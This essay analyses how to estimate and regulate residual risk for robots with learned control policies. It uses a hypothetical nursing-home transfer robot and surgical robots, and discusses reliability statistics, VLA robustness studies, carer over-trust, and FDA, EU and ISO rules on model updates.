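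SRT-H has an upper and a lower neural network. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, an article on the project, the upper network processes the five latest endoscope images every three seconds. It outputs the next step in words, such as "place second clip on left tube", and indicates whether the robot needs to correct itself. If so, it also outputs a correction, such as "move right arm to the right". The lower network turns the selected instruction and the camera images into about two seconds of arm movement. The robot pauses for people to load clips and change tools.

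Both networks learned by imitating recorded human operators. According to the project page for *SRT-H* (2025), the operators also deliberately put the instruments in bad positions, such as a missed grasp, and recorded how to recover. This training mattered because the robot corrected itself about six times per procedure on average, as ZME Science's *AI-Powered Surgical Robot Performed a Full Operation with Zero Help from Humans* reports.

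The approximation 3/*n* is too rough for eight trials, but the exact formula gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/8), or about 31%, so the result is compatible with a robot that fails on nearly one gallbladder in three. Failure here means not completing the task, which need not injure anyone if a surgeon can take over.

Counting individual steps gives the same upper limit for the whole procedure. The robot completed 17 steps on each organ, or 136 in all, which gives an upper limit of about 2.2% per step if the steps are independent. At that rate, a 17-step procedure would fail 31% of the time.

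The conditions were also easier than in surgery. The organs did not bleed or move with breathing. For the training data, the team exposed the duct and artery beforehand, held the tissue in place with a third arm and a rack, and excluded about 10% of organs for abnormal anatomy, such as an artery crossing the duct (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *ImitateCholec*). If the team chose the eight test organs in the same way, even the 31% limit does not apply to unusual anatomy.

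*EndoRSI* (2026) reports that a learned policy for steering an endoscopic robot through excised tissue succeeded in all 21 attempts. The 95% interval for the success rate starts at 84.5%. The attempts included repeats on the same specimens, so they were probably not independent, and *EndoRSI* calls its intervals descriptive. A novice operating the robot by hand also succeeded in all 21 attempts, which suggests the task was not very demanding.

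In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026), Yee, Oh and colleagues went further and let a learned policy remove the appendix from live rabbits, with a surgeon telling it which phase to perform. It succeeded in three of four animals. In the fourth, the arm's controller stopped the attempt before the policy could act. The upper limit on the robot's failure rate is 75% if that counts as a failure and 63% if the fourth animal is left out. The experiment is impressive evidence that such a robot can work, but four animals are far too few to estimate how often it fails.

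### Failure rates too low to test

Aviation engineers faced the same problem decades earlier. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. Testing one unit would take an expected 1.14 million years or so to produce a single failure, and testing 10,000 units at once would take about 114 years.

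Butler and Finelli argued that no feasible amount of testing could demonstrate failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour, a range they called ultrareliability. The transfer robot's fracture rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per powered hour is just above this threshold, so a large fleet could demonstrate it. Its rate of fatal crushings, about 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, is far below the threshold, so by their argument testing could not demonstrate it.

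Littlewood and Strigini rejected two apparent shortcuts. One was to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. On data from one experimental program, this method required removing 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. They attributed such long waits to the fact that testing finds the frequent faults first, so each remaining fault is rarer and contributes less to the failure rate.

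The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the majority decide. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two or more fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But in Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 versions of a program, different versions failed on the same inputs much more often than independence would predict, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Showing that two versions rarely fail together takes as long as testing the whole system.

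Littlewood and Strigini reached the same limit by a different argument. They found that after *t* hours without a failure, an observer with no prior knowledge should expect only an even chance of another *t* hours without one. By this calculation, a fleet that had just completed a year without a fatal crushing would have a 50% chance of another such year. Most engineers would find that absurdly pessimistic for a well-designed robot, but their extra confidence comes from knowing the design rather than from the clean year.

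A maker's good record gives only limited assurance about its next robot. If the projects are comparable and nothing else is known, a maker that succeeded in all *n* earlier projects has a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of succeeding in the next. A company whose five earlier robots all met their targets would still have a 1 in 7 chance of missing the target with its next robot.

These results do not show that care robots need such low failure rates. In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop questions that requirement even for critical software. Littlewood and Strigini themselves gave robotic surgery as an example where a moderately dependable machine would often reduce risk, because human surgeons also make mistakes. Suppose an ordinary hoist broke one hip per 100,000 lifts. Showing that the robot is no worse would take 300,000 transfers without a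 fracture, or about 103 robot-years. That much testing is expensive but possible, though it would not show that the robot achieves a rate of one in a million.

### Combining a clean run with earlier evidence

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the failure rate based on earlier evidence, and updates it with the test results. But earlier evidence rarely justifies a complete distribution, and an optimistic choice can make a short test look conclusive. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor has to state only a few beliefs. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains that the method then gives the least favourable result from all the priors consistent with those beliefs.

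Suppose the maker wants to show that slips occur in at most 1 in 10,000 transfers (*b*). From bench tests and experience with an older gripper, the assessor has confidence *θ* that the true rate is no higher than 1 in 100,000 (*ε*). The worst prior puts all of this favourable belief exactly at *ε*, because a lower rate would fit the clean run even better. It puts all the doubt just above *b*, where an inadequate robot is hardest to detect. After *n* transfers without a slip, confidence that the robot meets the target is at least:

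*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *b*)ⁿ]

| Prior confidence in 1 in 100,000 | Slip-free transfers for 95% confidence in 1 in 10,000 | Robot-years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32,700 | 11.2 |
| 75% | 20,500 | 7.0 |
| 90% | 8,300 | 2.8 |

Good prior evidence can therefore cut the number of test transfers by nearly three quarters, while an assessor with only 50% prior confidence needs slightly more than the rule of three suggests. The prior belief also has to be about a failure rate lower than the target. If the assessor were 90% confident that the robot met the target of 1 in 10,000 but had no view about lower rates, no number of clean transfers would raise the guaranteed confidence above 90%. The worst prior consistent with that belief would give good and bad robots almost the same failure rate, so a clean run could not distinguish them.

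The 90% is the weak point because it relies on engineering judgement. Demonstrating a slip rate of 1 in 100,000 by testing alone would take 300,000 transfers, so the assessor is using that judgement to support a stronger claim than the test does. A reviewer should ask for the evidence behind the 90% before looking at the formula.

*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) applies the method without assuming that tests are independent, which would suit a robot that keeps lifting the same 40 people. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate the worst-case probability that software will run without failure in future. A care home may find this probability more useful than confidence in a failure rate.

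### Simulated trials

A simulator could run millions of lifts without risk to anyone, but those lifts do not simply add to *n*, because the simulated failure rate could be lower than the real one. If it is too low by at most *d*, then after *N* simulated lifts without a failure, the upper limit on the real rate is about 3/*N* + *d*. Thirty million such lifts reduce 3/*N* to 1 in 10 million. But if the simulator omits a kind of slip that happens once in 10,000 real transfers, such as a strap sliding on a silk nightdress, *d* is 1 in 10,000 and further simulation cannot reduce it. Showing that *d* is below 1 in a million by comparing the simulator with reality would again take about 3 million real transfers.

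Current simulators for surgical robots have much larger errors. Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK*, trained a video model to predict what a robot's camera will show after each movement. They compared success rates in simulated and real attempts at tasks such as picking up a needle and tying a knot. The rates correlated fairly well (*r* = 0.72), but the simulated rates were on average 14 percentage points too high. In some simulated videos, a needle jumped into a gripper that had missed it. When the team left failed attempts out of the training data, the overestimate rose to 32.5 points.

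A simulator like this can help a developer choose which policy to try next on a real robot, as Zbinden and colleagues propose, but it is too inaccurate to support a claim about rare failures. A policy that never failed in simulation would fail about one real attempt in seven if the simulator's average error applied to it.

Yee and colleagues' simulator erred in the opposite direction. The chosen policy strained the instrument's entry point beyond the permitted limit in 3 of 16 simulated runs, but never did so on the real robot with a rabbit cadaver or in the live animals. The simulator was still useful for comparing 31 designs. When the team retrained more of the vision network, the policy's errors on recorded data fell while dangerous runs in the simulator rose from 6% to 69%. A developer who checked only the recorded data would have preferred the more dangerous versions.

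Simulation is therefore better at finding failures than at showing that they are rare. The maker of a transfer robot could simulate a resident fainting in a thousand positions, then reproduce any resulting fall with a mannequin. If the simulator has a good record of predicting real slips, the maker could also use it to justify some of the prior confidence. If that raised the assessor's prior confidence from 50% to 75%, the maker would need about 12,000 fewer real transfers, or roughly four fewer robot-years of testing.

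## Where learned behaviour breaks the risk estimate

The frameworks for judging residual risk all need an estimate of how often a robot will do harm or how often its protection will fail. Those estimates rest on five assumptions: engineers can list the hazards in advance, the probability of failure is stable, failures are independent, a person can step in, and benefits and risks fall on a known population. These assumptions hold only imperfectly for a robot with a fixed program, and much less well for one whose behaviour is learned.

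Much of the evidence concerns vision-language-action (VLA) models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output the movements of a robot arm. Roboticists call a trained controller like this a policy, and often test policies on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a stove. These experiments count failed tasks rather than injuries, and the policies are research models, so their success rates are no guide to how often a transfer robot would injure someone. They do indicate which changes make a learned policy more likely to fail.

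### Harm with nothing broken

Clause 5.4 of ISO 14971 requires the manufacturer to identify hazards and hazardous situations, and every later step depends on that list. Engineers can build much of the list by asking how each component might fail. For a learned policy, this question misses some hazards, because the robot can do the wrong thing while every component works.

In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) instructed a simulated arm to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When they removed the bottle, the arm still reached for the place where it usually stood and grasped the air. When they replaced it with alphabet soup, the arm reached for the soup. Changing the instruction to "xxx" barely altered the movement. Zhou and colleagues attribute these failures to memorised movements. LIBERO's test tasks are almost identical to its training tasks, so a policy can score over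 90% without responding to what is in front of it. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) named a different object in the instruction. Success fell nearly to zero, and the arm tended to carry out the original task.

A transfer robot with this weakness might close its grip where a resident's shoulders usually are, even when she is leaning to one side. Its camera, processor and motors would pass every check, and the PFH of its contact stop would not include the event.

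ISO 14971 can work fairly well for learned behaviour if the maker lists wrong actions instead of broken parts, as Stefanakos and colleagues did for their mammography robot. The list would then include "grips when nobody is in position", whatever the cause. The number of ways to hurt someone in a sling is also limited. But the maker can't list all the camera images that would trigger each wrong action, so *P1*, the probability of the hazardous situation, remains hard to estimate. The maker may therefore have to judge the risk by severity alone.

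### A failure rate that changes with the room

Under clause 5.5, the manufacturer estimates the risk from each hazardous situation. For the hypothetical transfer robot, *P1* is one slip in 10,000 transfers, and the same figure applies to every resident, room and time of day.

Fei and colleagues tested ten models on simulated tasks after changing one of seven things, including the camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting pose and the lighting. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, of four models.

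| Model | No change | Camera viewpoint | Starting pose | Lighting | Object layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 85.8 | 77.1 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.6 | 70.4 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 73.0 | 70.3 |

OpenVLA-OFT uses a camera on the robot's wrist as well as one that views the whole scene. A version without the wrist camera did about as well in normal conditions, but its success rate fell to 68% when the lighting changed and to 17% when the scene camera moved.

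Newer policies do better. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a model that succeeded in 97% of standard LIBERO attempts and, without extra training, in 80% of the 10,030 LIBERO-Plus variants. Other kinds of change still cause large drops in success. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven VLA models in 93,800 simulated attempts. They applied 22 kinds of change, such as blurred images, delayed commands and missing data on the arm's position, at three strengths. Success rates fell from 79–97% to 40–63%. Two models that both scored 95% in normal conditions scored 57% and 50% with the changes, so a buyer could not have told from the standard test which was more robust.

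On real robots, too, moving a camera slightly can greatly reduce a policy's success rate. In *VLA-REPLICA*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained nine policies to control a cheap arm inside a photographer's light box. One of them, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, folded a towel in 15 of 15 attempts. It succeeded 11 times with the box's lights off, and only 6 times after the team moved the wrist camera 2 centimetres to the left.

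Training can reduce this sensitivity, though the gain depends on the task. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a method designed for unfamiliar camera positions succeeded in all 30 attempts at a task with a laptop lid. At a headphone task that needed precise alignment, it succeeded in 14 of 30 attempts, compared with 5 for ordinary training on several views. *WLA³* (2026) reports 82% average success on six real tasks with unfamiliar object positions, lighting and backgrounds, about 16 percentage points higher than π0.5.

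The evidence on how much lighting affects learned policies is mixed. In the simulations of *RoboLab* (2026), policies still succeeded in 90% to 100% of attempts when brightness changed by a factor of 500. In the real-robot tests of *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026), lighting had the smallest effect of the factors examined, and distracting objects had the largest. But switching off the lights in Huang and colleagues' box reduced π0.5's success at putting blocks in a container from 7 of 15 attempts to 2.

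Part of the explanation may be the camera. *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* (2026) describes 80 runs on a real robot arm in which the room light fell by a factor of 11.5 but the recorded images were barely darker. A care home therefore can't use a light meter to tell whether a bedroom is bright enough for its robot. The maker would have to check the images.

Suppose the transfer robot's grip slips in 8 of every 100,000 transfers in good light and 50 of every 100,000 in poor light. If 5% of transfers are in poor light, the average is about 1 in 10,000, as the maker estimated. In a home where half of transfers are in dim bedrooms, the rate is 29 in 100,000, nearly three times as high.

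The maker can deal with this under ISO 14971 by estimating *P1* separately for each condition, along with how often that condition occurs in homes. But each condition needs its own trials, so ten conditions require about ten times as much testing. The maker also has to think of the conditions first, and a camera that a bed rail has pushed 2 centimetres sideways is easy to overlook.

### One model in a thousand robots

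Several calculations assume that failures are independent. In the guide to ISO 14971, *P1* is the product of the probabilities of separate events. Machinery engineers duplicate channels and account for shared causes of failure with a factor *β*, the share of failures that disable both channels.

Suppose two cameras on the transfer robot each feed a copy of the model that checks the sling, and the robot lifts only if both copies classify the sling as secure. This protects the resident if one camera fails. But if one copy misses a slipped strap, the other probably will too, because the copies have the same parameters and nearly the same view. For such errors *β* is close to 1, and Lundteigen's formula gives nearly the same failure rate for two channels as for one.

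A second model of a different design might help with some errors. When Chen and colleagues added a distracting instruction, one model kept 72% of its normal success rate and another kept less than 1%. But when they blocked part of the camera's view, all seven models kept only 23% to 44%. A second model might therefore catch a misunderstood command but miss a strap under a blanket. These per-model averages don't show whether two models fail in the same attempts, so a maker would still have to measure *β* for its own pair.

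The robots in a fleet share a model, which affects how injuries cluster. Huang and colleagues duplicated their arm, cameras and light box at another site and ran four of the policies there. Each policy's average success rate on the ten familiar tasks was within about one percentage point of its rate at the original site. If the transfer robots are as alike, all 1,000 will share any weakness found in one.

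In the invented fleet, three broken hips a year might be three unrelated accidents. The same long-run average could come from a fleet that injures nobody in most years but breaks 58 hips in one year out of 20 because a supplier has changed the colour of the slings. Nineteen years without an injury would then be poor evidence about the risk in the twentieth. The probability per transfer, averaged over 20 years, is one in a million in both cases, so both risks fall in the same cell of a risk matrix. ISO 14971 doesn't prevent the maker from considering clusters when it judges the overall residual risk, but the usual calculation doesn't reveal them.

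One advantage of the shared model is that a fault report from one nursing home is a warning to all the others, which is rarely true of one carer's mistake.

### A carer who has to notice in time

*P2*, the probability that a hazardous situation leads to harm, often depends on somebody stepping in. Suppose there are 300 slips a year across the fleet, and one in 100 breaks a hip because a carer usually steadies the resident. That is three broken hips a year. If the carer stopped paying attention, one slip in 20 would break a hip, or about 15 a year. The risk estimate in ISO 13849-1 relies on a similar assumption about whether people can avoid the harm, and Level 2 autonomy requires a human who watches and can intervene.

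Experiments in medicine suggest that people often accept a machine's wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%.

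In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 68 clinicians, 59 of them nurses, 21 fictional cases each, with AI recommendations that were deliberately wrong in 11 of them. The clinicians learned after every case whether the recommendation had been right. They still accepted half of the wrong ones, even though they reported trusting those less. A carer may likewise feel uneasy about a lift and let it continue. Effort probably matters too, because stopping a transfer means lowering the resident and fitting the sling again. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion if the correction took extra work.

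In both clinical experiments, the on-screen advice contained errors in a quarter to a half of cases. A carer beside a transfer robot would see far fewer errors, which could make her less watchful. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* summarises research finding that people tend to monitor highly reliable systems less well. A home with five robots would have one or two slips a year, so an individual carer might go years without seeing one.

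This means *P1* and *P2* are not independent. If the manufacturer made slips ten times rarer, and carers then relaxed so much that one slip in 20 broke a hip instead of one in 100, the fracture rate would only halve.

An attentive carer also needs time to take over. Someone who drops from one metre reaches the floor in less than half a second. In *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025), operators who were ready to intervene took 3 to 10 seconds to stop an industrial robot and take manual control. Levendovics, Drexler and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover*, cite takeover times of 1.9 to 25.7 seconds for drivers in no immediate danger. In their own experiment, 15 participants drove a simulated car from the console of a da Vinci surgical robot. Direct evidence from surgery is harder to find. *Performance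 and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* names completion time as one of the most common measures in that field, but a robot's suturing speed does not indicate how fast a surgeon could take over.

*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) found that novices and more experienced operators differed significantly in when they intervened. Familiarity led the more experienced operators to give a robot more time to recover by itself. Waiting is sensible when a robot is stuck beside a wall, but less so when a strap is sliding.

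An alarm could help the carer if it were accurate. *Autonomous Robotic Navigation for Endovascular Brain-Computer Interface Access* (2026) describes a robot that steers a wire through blood vessels, with a model that predicts failure. In simulation the predictor detected at least 99.3% of failures. On a physical model of the vessels its risk score rose before failures but also during successful runs, often past the threshold for a warning. If the transfer robot had an alarm that caught every slip but also went off in 1 of every 100 safe transfers, the home with five robots would have about 146 false alarms a year and one or two real ones.

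The frameworks can handle the problem if the maker doesn't rely on the carer to prevent harm. ISO 13849-1 already suggests this approach for a resident who can't move, and a maker could estimate *P2* as if no carer were in the room. If the maker does want to count the carer, it should measure how often carers catch failures that the test team has planted, preferably at the end of a night shift. It should also check whether a carer will be there at all. One reason Agler gives for autonomy is that self-adjusting ventilators could let staff look after more patients when resources are short. A nursing home might buy transfer robots for the same reason.

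### Averages that hide a group at higher risk

Benefit-risk analysis depends on knowing whom the robot will serve. Under the MDR, risks are weighed against benefits "to the patient", and US rules require clinically significant results in a significant portion of the intended population. An average across patients can easily satisfy both tests.

Suppose 2% of residents have a stiff, bent shoulder that the robot's grip model handles badly. They suffer a hip fracture in 25 of every million transfers, compared with 0.5 per million for everyone else. The average is still about one in a million, but this small group has half of the fractures. A resident who is lifted twice a day has a yearly risk of about 1 in 55 in this group and 1 in 2,700 outside it. The robot could easily be worth the risk for most residents but not for those in this group.

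Fixed programs can also treat some people worse than others, but engineers can read the rule and see whom it fits. With a learned model, they have to test to find the people it treats worse, and these tests usually involve few people. *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions* (2025) tested a learned dressing robot in 264 trials, but on only 12 people. If about 2% of residents had a stiff shoulder and a transfer-robot maker chose 12 residents at random, there would be a 78% chance that none of the 12 had one, and repeating the lifts with the same people would not change that.

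The population also includes the people who operate the device. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment in which 20 operators used the same AI-assisted ultrasound system to scan the same five patients. The model's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator. Five patients are too few for a general conclusion, but carers who fit slings differently could plausibly cause similar variation.

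Here the frameworks need little change. The maker can recruit test participants from groups it has reason to worry about, estimate their risk separately, and exclude them from the intended use if the balance of benefit and risk is poor. *Physical Twins* (2026), which calls for more attention to differences between users, describes a physical replica of a patient with joint limits like those of a human shoulder. A maker could also test on such a replica, giving it a stiff shoulder and letting the robot mishandle it repeatedly. These measures don't protect groups that nobody has thought of, which only wider testing or injury reports are likely to reveal.

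### Human carers as the comparison

People violate most of these assumptions too. A carer's error rate changes with the room, the resident and the hour, and nobody can list every mistake she might make. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment misread about one mammogram in five even when they were given correct suggestions. *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery* notes that collisions between the robot's arm, the bedside assistant and the patient are common in operations where a surgeon controls every movement, partly because the surgeon can't see the table clearly from the console.

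*Anesthesia Management via an Automated Control System for Propofol, Remifentanil, and Rocuronium* found an automated system no worse than anaesthesiologists at controlling sedation, pain relief and muscle relaxation. The system used a simple control algorithm with added safety mechanisms, so the result is better evidence for automation than for learned behaviour.

The best argument for a frozen model is that it is repeatable, which allows two checks that a manager can't do with night-shift staff. The maker can test one copy and expect the others to behave similarly, as Huang and colleagues' second arm did. It can also investigate a failure by running the same images through the same model again.

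This is a good reason to judge a robot against the care it replaces rather than against perfection. It does not fix the robot's own risk estimate, because the comparison needs an injury rate for both the robot and human carers. The rate for carers is often missing, and the one used earlier, one broken hip per 100,000 hoist lifts, was invented. A maker could obtain a real rate by recording injuries in several nursing homes before the robots arrive. It should record them by type of resident and time of day, since a robot that causes fewer injuries than the average carer in the afternoon may still cause more than carers do in a dark bedroom.

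### ISO/TS 24971-2 and vision-language-action models

In June, ISO (2026) published ISO/TS 24971-2, a supplement on applying ISO 14971 to medical devices that use machine learning. It goes through ISO 14971 clause by clause and explains what to consider when a device contains a learned model. According to the final draft that ISO (2026) put to a vote in February, the supplement adds no new requirements or risk management process. It could help makers of transfer robots, but it does not cover delivery robots.

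The draft describes training data and test data as separate sets with no overlap. It recommends that the risk management team include people who know what the data mean in clinical practice. The maker should set the model's acceptance criteria at the start, so that test results can't influence them. These criteria should be separate from the criteria for acceptable risk. For example, a sling-checking model might meet its 99.9% accuracy target while the robot still drops too many people. An annex explains bias, which the draft defines as a systematic difference in the treatment of certain people, groups or objects.

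NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026) describes the published specification. A 15-row table in the specification links causes such as poor data, overfitting and excessive trust to hazardous situations, harms and possible controls, which should help makers compile a fuller list of hazards. For the period after sale, the specification distinguishes between improving the concept, retraining the model and continuous learning. Under the specification, the risk management plan should cover what triggers retraining and how often the maker checks for drift, a gradual change in the model's performance or its data.

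Another annex has a six-level scale of autonomy whose last level is full autonomy with continuous learning. Combining autonomy and learning in one scale is a little unfortunate, since a robot can act alone with a frozen model or keep learning under close supervision.

NSF criticises the specification for its lack of numbers. The specification mentions thresholds for drift and sample sizes for patient groups but does not develop methods for setting either. A manufacturer would learn from it that dim bedrooms might matter, but not how many transfers to test in them.

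The specification also excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI, which probably covers most robots that use VLA models. A typical VLA model is built on a pretrained vision-language model, and several of those that Chen and colleagues tested generate movements by diffusion or flow matching, which image generators also use. A maker could reply that its model outputs joint movements, not text. NSF calls the exclusion "conceptually leaky" because generative models are machine-learning models by the specification's own definition, and makers of hybrid systems will have to draw the line themselves and justify it in their risk files. That line would be hard to draw for the gallbladder robot SRT-H, whose upper network selects the next step in words.

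The exclusion is defensible. NSF observes that the guidance suits models with a limited range of outputs and a known right answer. A model that classifies a sling as secure or insecure fits that description. But there are many safe ways to lift a person, so the output of a model that generates a whole lift can't be compared with a single correct movement. Extending the same advice to VLA models might have given makers false confidence.

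Despite the exclusion, ISO 14971 still applies in full to such a robot. Its maker can still use the table of hazards but will have to devise its own tests for the failures that Zhou and colleagues found. For example, it could test whether the robot starts a lift when the sling is empty or the instruction makes no sense.

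## Updates, incident reports and reopening the decision

A manufacturer judges residual risk for one version of a robot, using the evidence it has at the time. That judgement can become outdated if the manufacturer retrains the robot's model or nursing homes report injuries that nobody predicted. US and EU law both require a new decision after some changes but allow many planned changes without one, so it matters who checks the plan.

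### When a change needs a new decision

In the United States, a maker needs a new 510(k), a submission to the FDA that compares the device with an older one, if it makes a major change to the intended use or any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The rule for devices with premarket approval is broader and generally covers every change that affects safety or effectiveness. A retrained grip model would usually need a submission under either rule, because retraining is meant to change how well the robot holds people.

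In December 2022, Congress created an exception for changes described in a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which a maker can submit with its device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without another submission.

The EU's MDR has no express equivalent, and its rules on changes depend on the device's class. For class III devices, a notified body must approve any change that could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use. For most class IIa and IIb devices, the maker must tell the notified body about planned substantial changes to its quality system or product range, and the body decides whether another audit is needed. The phrase "significant changes" comes from the MDR's transitional rules, under which a device with a certificate from the old directives loses its right to stay on sale if the maker significantly changes its design or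 purpose. A class I transfer robot generally has no notified body, so its maker alone decides whether a retrained model still meets Annex I.

The EU Machinery Regulation requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". To qualify, a change must create a new hazard or increase an existing risk, and it must make certain further protection necessary, such as a guard that requires alterations to the safety control system. The manufacturer must also not have foreseen or planned the change. If the maker of a delivery robot plans monthly retraining from the start, it therefore does not have to repeat the assessment under this definition when it retrains, even if one version detects fewer of the people in the corridor. The maker is still responsible if the robot is dangerous. If a notified body has carried out a type examination of the robot's stop function, the maker must also tell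 that body about changes that could affect conformity.

The AI Act is stricter about what counts as planned. In Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, the definition of substantial modification exempts only changes the provider foresaw or planned in the initial conformity assessment. For systems that continue to learn, Article 43(4) exempts changes the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. A notified body would therefore see the planned changes to a surgical robot before the robot went on sale. Its maker would still need any approval the MDR requires for a change. These AI Act rules will apply directly to medical devices from August 2028, but not to machinery.

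### A plan in three parts

The FDA finalized *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* in December 2024 (FDA, 2024) and reissued it in August 2025 with the same three-part plan (FDA, 2025). The right-hand column below applies that plan to the invented transfer robot.

| Part | Contents | Transfer robot |
|---|---|---|
| Description of Modifications | Each planned change, the reason for it, how often it will happen, and whether people or software will carry it out | Retrain the grip model every month on images of residents within the existing weight limits |
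| Modification Protocol | Methods for collecting data, retraining, testing and installing, with acceptance criteria set in advance | The new model must recognise at least as many insecure grips as the original in a sealed set of test images |
| Impact Assessment | Benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together | A firmer grip may cause fewer slips but more bruises |

The FDA recommends that the maker limit changes to a small number of specific ones it can test. The test data should generally come from different sites than the training data. If a new version fails its criteria and the maker cannot resolve the failure, the maker must record the result and leave the old version in place.

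A plan doesn't cover everything that retraining might achieve. In one of the FDA's invented examples, a company retrains software that detects when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable, and finds that the new model can also predict instability. The company needs a new submission before it can advertise this, because its plan included no method for testing predictions. By the same reasoning, if a transfer robot's maker had excluded residents with stiff shoulders from the intended use, it could not start including them just because a retrained model seemed to hold them well. In another example, the company needs a new submission even though the change is in its plan, because it has to use a different reference standard to judge the model's answers.

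The FDA wants makers to compare each new version with both the previous version and the original. Comparing with the original prevents small losses from adding up, as they can in a chain of predicates. Similarly, another maker that uses a device with a PCCP as its predicate must compare its own robot with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. This protection is incomplete, because a changed version can become a predicate once it has gone through its own 510(k).

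In June 2025, the FDA cleared Moon Surgical's Maestro, a robot that moves a surgeon's camera, with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) covering two changes to the model that recognises instruments. The first retrains the model on new data to detect the current types of instrument more accurately and across more brands. The second adds a new type, cautery hooks, which cut tissue with heat. Each new version must pass the same tests as before with "equivalent performance metrics", but the public summary gives no figures. A Moon employee installs the update, and users receive a release note and a new manual.

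The plan seems reasonable for this robot. It changes what the model recognises but not the arm's brakes or its limits on speed and torque, so the old evidence about those parts still applies. The surgeon is also watching the image. A similar plan would be harder to justify for a transfer robot, since a new grip model could match the old one on average but do worse with very thin residents. The FDA's guidance includes a question about which high-risk groups makers need to evaluate separately.

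Not every new surgical robot has such a plan. The FDA's database lists no authorised PCCP for a da Vinci SP system that the agency cleared on 2 December 2025 (FDA, 2025).

### Robots that keep learning in use

Maestro's model changes only when somebody installs a new one, but US and EU rules can also allow robots that learn continuously. The FDA will consider plans in which software makes the changes automatically. It decides case by case, considering the device's benefits and risks, and suggests that makers limit how far automatic updates can go. Article 43(4) of the AI Act expressly covers systems that continue to learn, and the Machinery Regulation permits learning that stays within the limits of the safety functions. The MDR has no specific rule on continuous learning.

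It is difficult to show in advance that behaviour nobody has yet observed will be acceptable. *ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a company's proposal for supervising robots after certification, proposes comparing a continually learning model with a "pre-approved change envelope", much like a PCCP. This works well if the limits concern something the robot can measure, such as the force of its grip, but much less well for a model that has to recognise a slipped strap, because no sensor reading shows when the model's judgement has become worse.

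### The cost of a monthly update

Even routine updates can replace a model before the fleet has made enough transfers to show that it meets the risk target. The 1,000 transfer robots make 2.92 million transfers a year, so if the maker replaces their model every month, each version makes about 243,000. If evidence from earlier versions does not carry over and a version causes no hip fractures, the rule of three implies that its fracture rate could still be as high as 1.2 in 100,000 transfers, twelve times the target of one in a million.

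| Versions per year | Transfers per version | Upper limit after no fractures | Fractures per year at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,920,000 | 1 in a million | 3 |
| 4 | 730,000 | 4 in a million | 12 |
| 12 | 243,000 | 12 in a million | 36 |
| 52 | 56,000 | 53 in a million | 156 |

If each robot learned separately, there would be 1,000 versions, each making about 243 transfers a month. For any one version, a month without fractures could rule out only a fracture rate above 1.2% per transfer.

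Twelve months without a fracture still show, with 95% confidence, that the average fracture rate of the twelve versions was no more than about one in a million. That is decent evidence that the maker's process for retraining and testing works. It is weaker evidence that any single version is safe, and the thirteenth could be the first with a serious fault.

Some evidence can reasonably carry over to a new version. If the cradle and the height of the lift stay the same, the chance that a slip breaks a hip (*P2*) is probably unchanged, unless the new version slips at a different point in the lift. The maker then mainly has to check how often the robot slips (*P1*).

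For a model that only classifies images, the maker can also run the new version on last month's recordings. If the old and new sling-checking models disagree on 300 of 243,000 transfers, people can inspect those 300, and the old results still apply to the rest. This method is much weaker for a model that controls the arm, because a different movement changes what the camera records next. To test that kind of model, the maker needs new lifts, real or simulated.

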